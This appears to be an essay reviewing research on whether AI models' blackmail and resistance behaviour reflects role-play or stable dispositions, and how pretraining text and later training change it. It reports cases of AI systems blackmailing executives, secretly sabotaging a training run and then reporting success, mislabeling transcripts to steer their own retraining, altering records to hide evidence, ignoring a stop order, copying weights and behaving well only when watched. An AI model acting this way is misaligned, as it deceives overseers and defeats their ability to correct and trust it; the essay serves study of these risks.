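Boudry, writing for Human Progress, thinks the blackmail results sound more alarming than they are. He says models are extremely good at continuing a story, and that every detail in this one pointed to blackmail. The executive's colleagues even mourned the AI's coming shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. Boudry quotes Séb Krier, who regards such behaviour as role-play that depends heavily on context. Krier says a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romantic novel.

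Some of the evidence fits this explanation better than the argument from goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI it was playing. It misbehaved much more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Changing the name affects which character the model plays without changing what the AI would gain from sabotage.

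The usual reply is that imitated resistance does the same damage as any other kind once a model can act. An executive who receives a blackmail email is no better off if the sender was only role-playing. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Fortune that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism. Boudry largely accepts this, and says that role-play equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

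The two sides still disagree about when resistance will occur. If models resist because they are playing a role, they should do so mainly in situations that resemble a story about a rogue machine, which most office work doesn't. Resistance should also appear in routine work if it comes from a stable disposition. Carlsmith also thinks it matters whether models are directly trying to imitate the kind of AI behaviour under study. A copied behaviour might be badly suited to the model's real circumstances, and better examples might replace it.

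### Telling a role from a disposition

A stable disposition should persist when the wording changes but the stakes stay the same. The 2025 results look more like a role, because a new name was enough to change the behaviour. Resistance that lasts through a long and varied task would suggest a disposition, since a role evoked by a few dramatic emails should fade as other material accumulates. A model with a disposition to protect something should also act differently when protecting it requires a different action, even if the story stays the same.

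In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about the last two. They tested newer models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent for an AI team that was planning to train a model. According to the files, Gemini had objected twice to the training method, on the grounds that it would remove the model's ability to withdraw consent, and had then lost permission to post on the subject.

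In one run Gemini intervened subtly, because the team would restart a cancelled job. It replaced a crucial input with zeros so that the training would have no effect, then reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and secretly in 11 of them. Most of the other eleven models sometimes intervened and told the team, but only one interfered secretly, in a single run.

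Gemini kept up its deception over many steps, not just in one dramatic reply. But the files had given it the role of a respected colleague whose objections the team had overruled, and in 12 of the 20 runs it mentioned that it might be in a test. The case shows how such a role could last. An agent that works for months relies on its own notes, and if those notes record a grievance, it will resume the role whenever it reads them.

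Lynch and colleagues also changed the incentives directly. They asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction to help cause distress to AI systems or to help run a surveillance programme. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage such behaviour in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" in this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%.

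Continuing a dramatic story is a poor explanation for the result, because the transcripts were the same in both conditions and a grading task has little drama. Opus 4.8 was choosing labels for their effect on training. Even with an option to decline, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases in the first condition. This is closer to resisting retraining than to resisting shutdown, and Bostrom expected AI systems to care more about preserving their goals than about surviving. The effect was much smaller in models from other companies. However, Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other models might do the same for causes they favor.

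The result changed at least one sceptic's mind. The newsletter Changing Lanes had published a *Book Review* arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never showed why a capable AI must want anything. The reviewer later added a note that these models seem to be "steering by anticipated consequences", which is a step toward having a goal, though not yet a goal.

A character can also choose actions for their consequences, so the experiment doesn't rule out Anthropic's idea that models play a character. The experiment suggests that a role and a disposition differ in degree. If training makes a model play the same character in nearly every situation, the character's aims predict the model's behaviour as well as a disposition would.

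### Changing what models read

In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The best way to check such a claim is to train similar models on different text and compare them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial news articles, research papers, science fiction stories and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total.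 These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would help an AI pursue many different goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers kept the rest out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

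| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it says an AI would act. But the bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising the rate of bad choices by six points in the scenarios they covered and not at all in others. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, so even the model that read the most about rogue AI did not reliably make bad choices. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

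The filtered model, which was trained on very little text about AI, chose well more often than the model trained on ordinary text. This suggests that human writing in general doesn't push models toward resistance, but that writing about AI does somewhat. The filter flagged more than 9% of the training text, though, so some other difference in the material may have contributed.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that picking one of two answers is much simpler than acting as an agent, and that they couldn't afford to train several copies of each model to check for chance variation. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and a test closer to real work. They further trained an experimental model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about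 blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues had pretrained their test models before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the models couldn't have learned to recognise the scenario from descriptions of it.

These results don't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might improve a model's behaviour whatever made it bad. The filtering experiment is more direct evidence about the cause. It also suggests that models learn bad behaviour from human writing, but it used models far too small to plan blackmail.

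### Obedience and conscience from the same source

Human writing describes rebellion, but it also describes employees who hand over their work and leave when their contract ends, soldiers who follow orders they dislike, and officials who resign in protest. A model that learns from all of this should be able to obey, rebel or refuse on principle, depending on which of these situations its own most resembles. Similarly, participants in Milgram's obedience experiments were more or less likely to obey depending on who else was in the room.

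Lynch and colleagues found this mixture within a single model. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In 13 of 20 runs, it altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. In another run, it discovered the payment and sent the facts to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop acting, but it later warned the investors.

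The second response is resistance to control, because the model ignored an order to stop, though many people would admire it in a human employee. Claude's false labels were similar, since it was often protecting another model's refusal to help with surveillance. Stories about rogue machines may therefore be a smaller problem than writing that praises people who disobeyed for a good cause. A model trained on the best human writing will have read a great deal of that praise, and it may be wrong about the facts when it decides to disobey too.

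### How later training changes the mixture

A commenter on the essay *the void* argues that training a model on writing about dangerous AI matters little because later training is much more powerful. The commenter imagines a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. If, to use invented numbers, the odds of getting the bad one start at 1 to 9 and gloomy writing about AI multiplies them by four, the chance of the bad character rises from 10% to about 31%. If later training then cuts those odds by a factor of 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.04%, compared with about 0.01% without the gloomy writing.

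This calculation assumes that later training covers the situation. Kutasov and colleagues think it didn't cover the blackmail tests. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. They think that when a test had it running a company's email, it fell back on what the text it was first trained on suggested an AI would do.

Training the model on examples of models declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with a tenth as much text, even though the model never faced a dilemma itself in those examples.

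Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's low score on the blackmail test was therefore a poor predictor of its other behaviour.

Later training can also replace one kind of misbehaviour with another. The replication of the Berkeley study followed a small open model through three stages of training. The model protected other models at about the same rate at each stage (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). Its rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but its rate of behaving well only when it thought someone was watching rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

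Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of good documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at making models harmless. They don't claim that such documents would protect a model whose training rewarded it for cheating. Rewarding cheating could train a model to override limits even if its training data contained no stories about rebellious machines.
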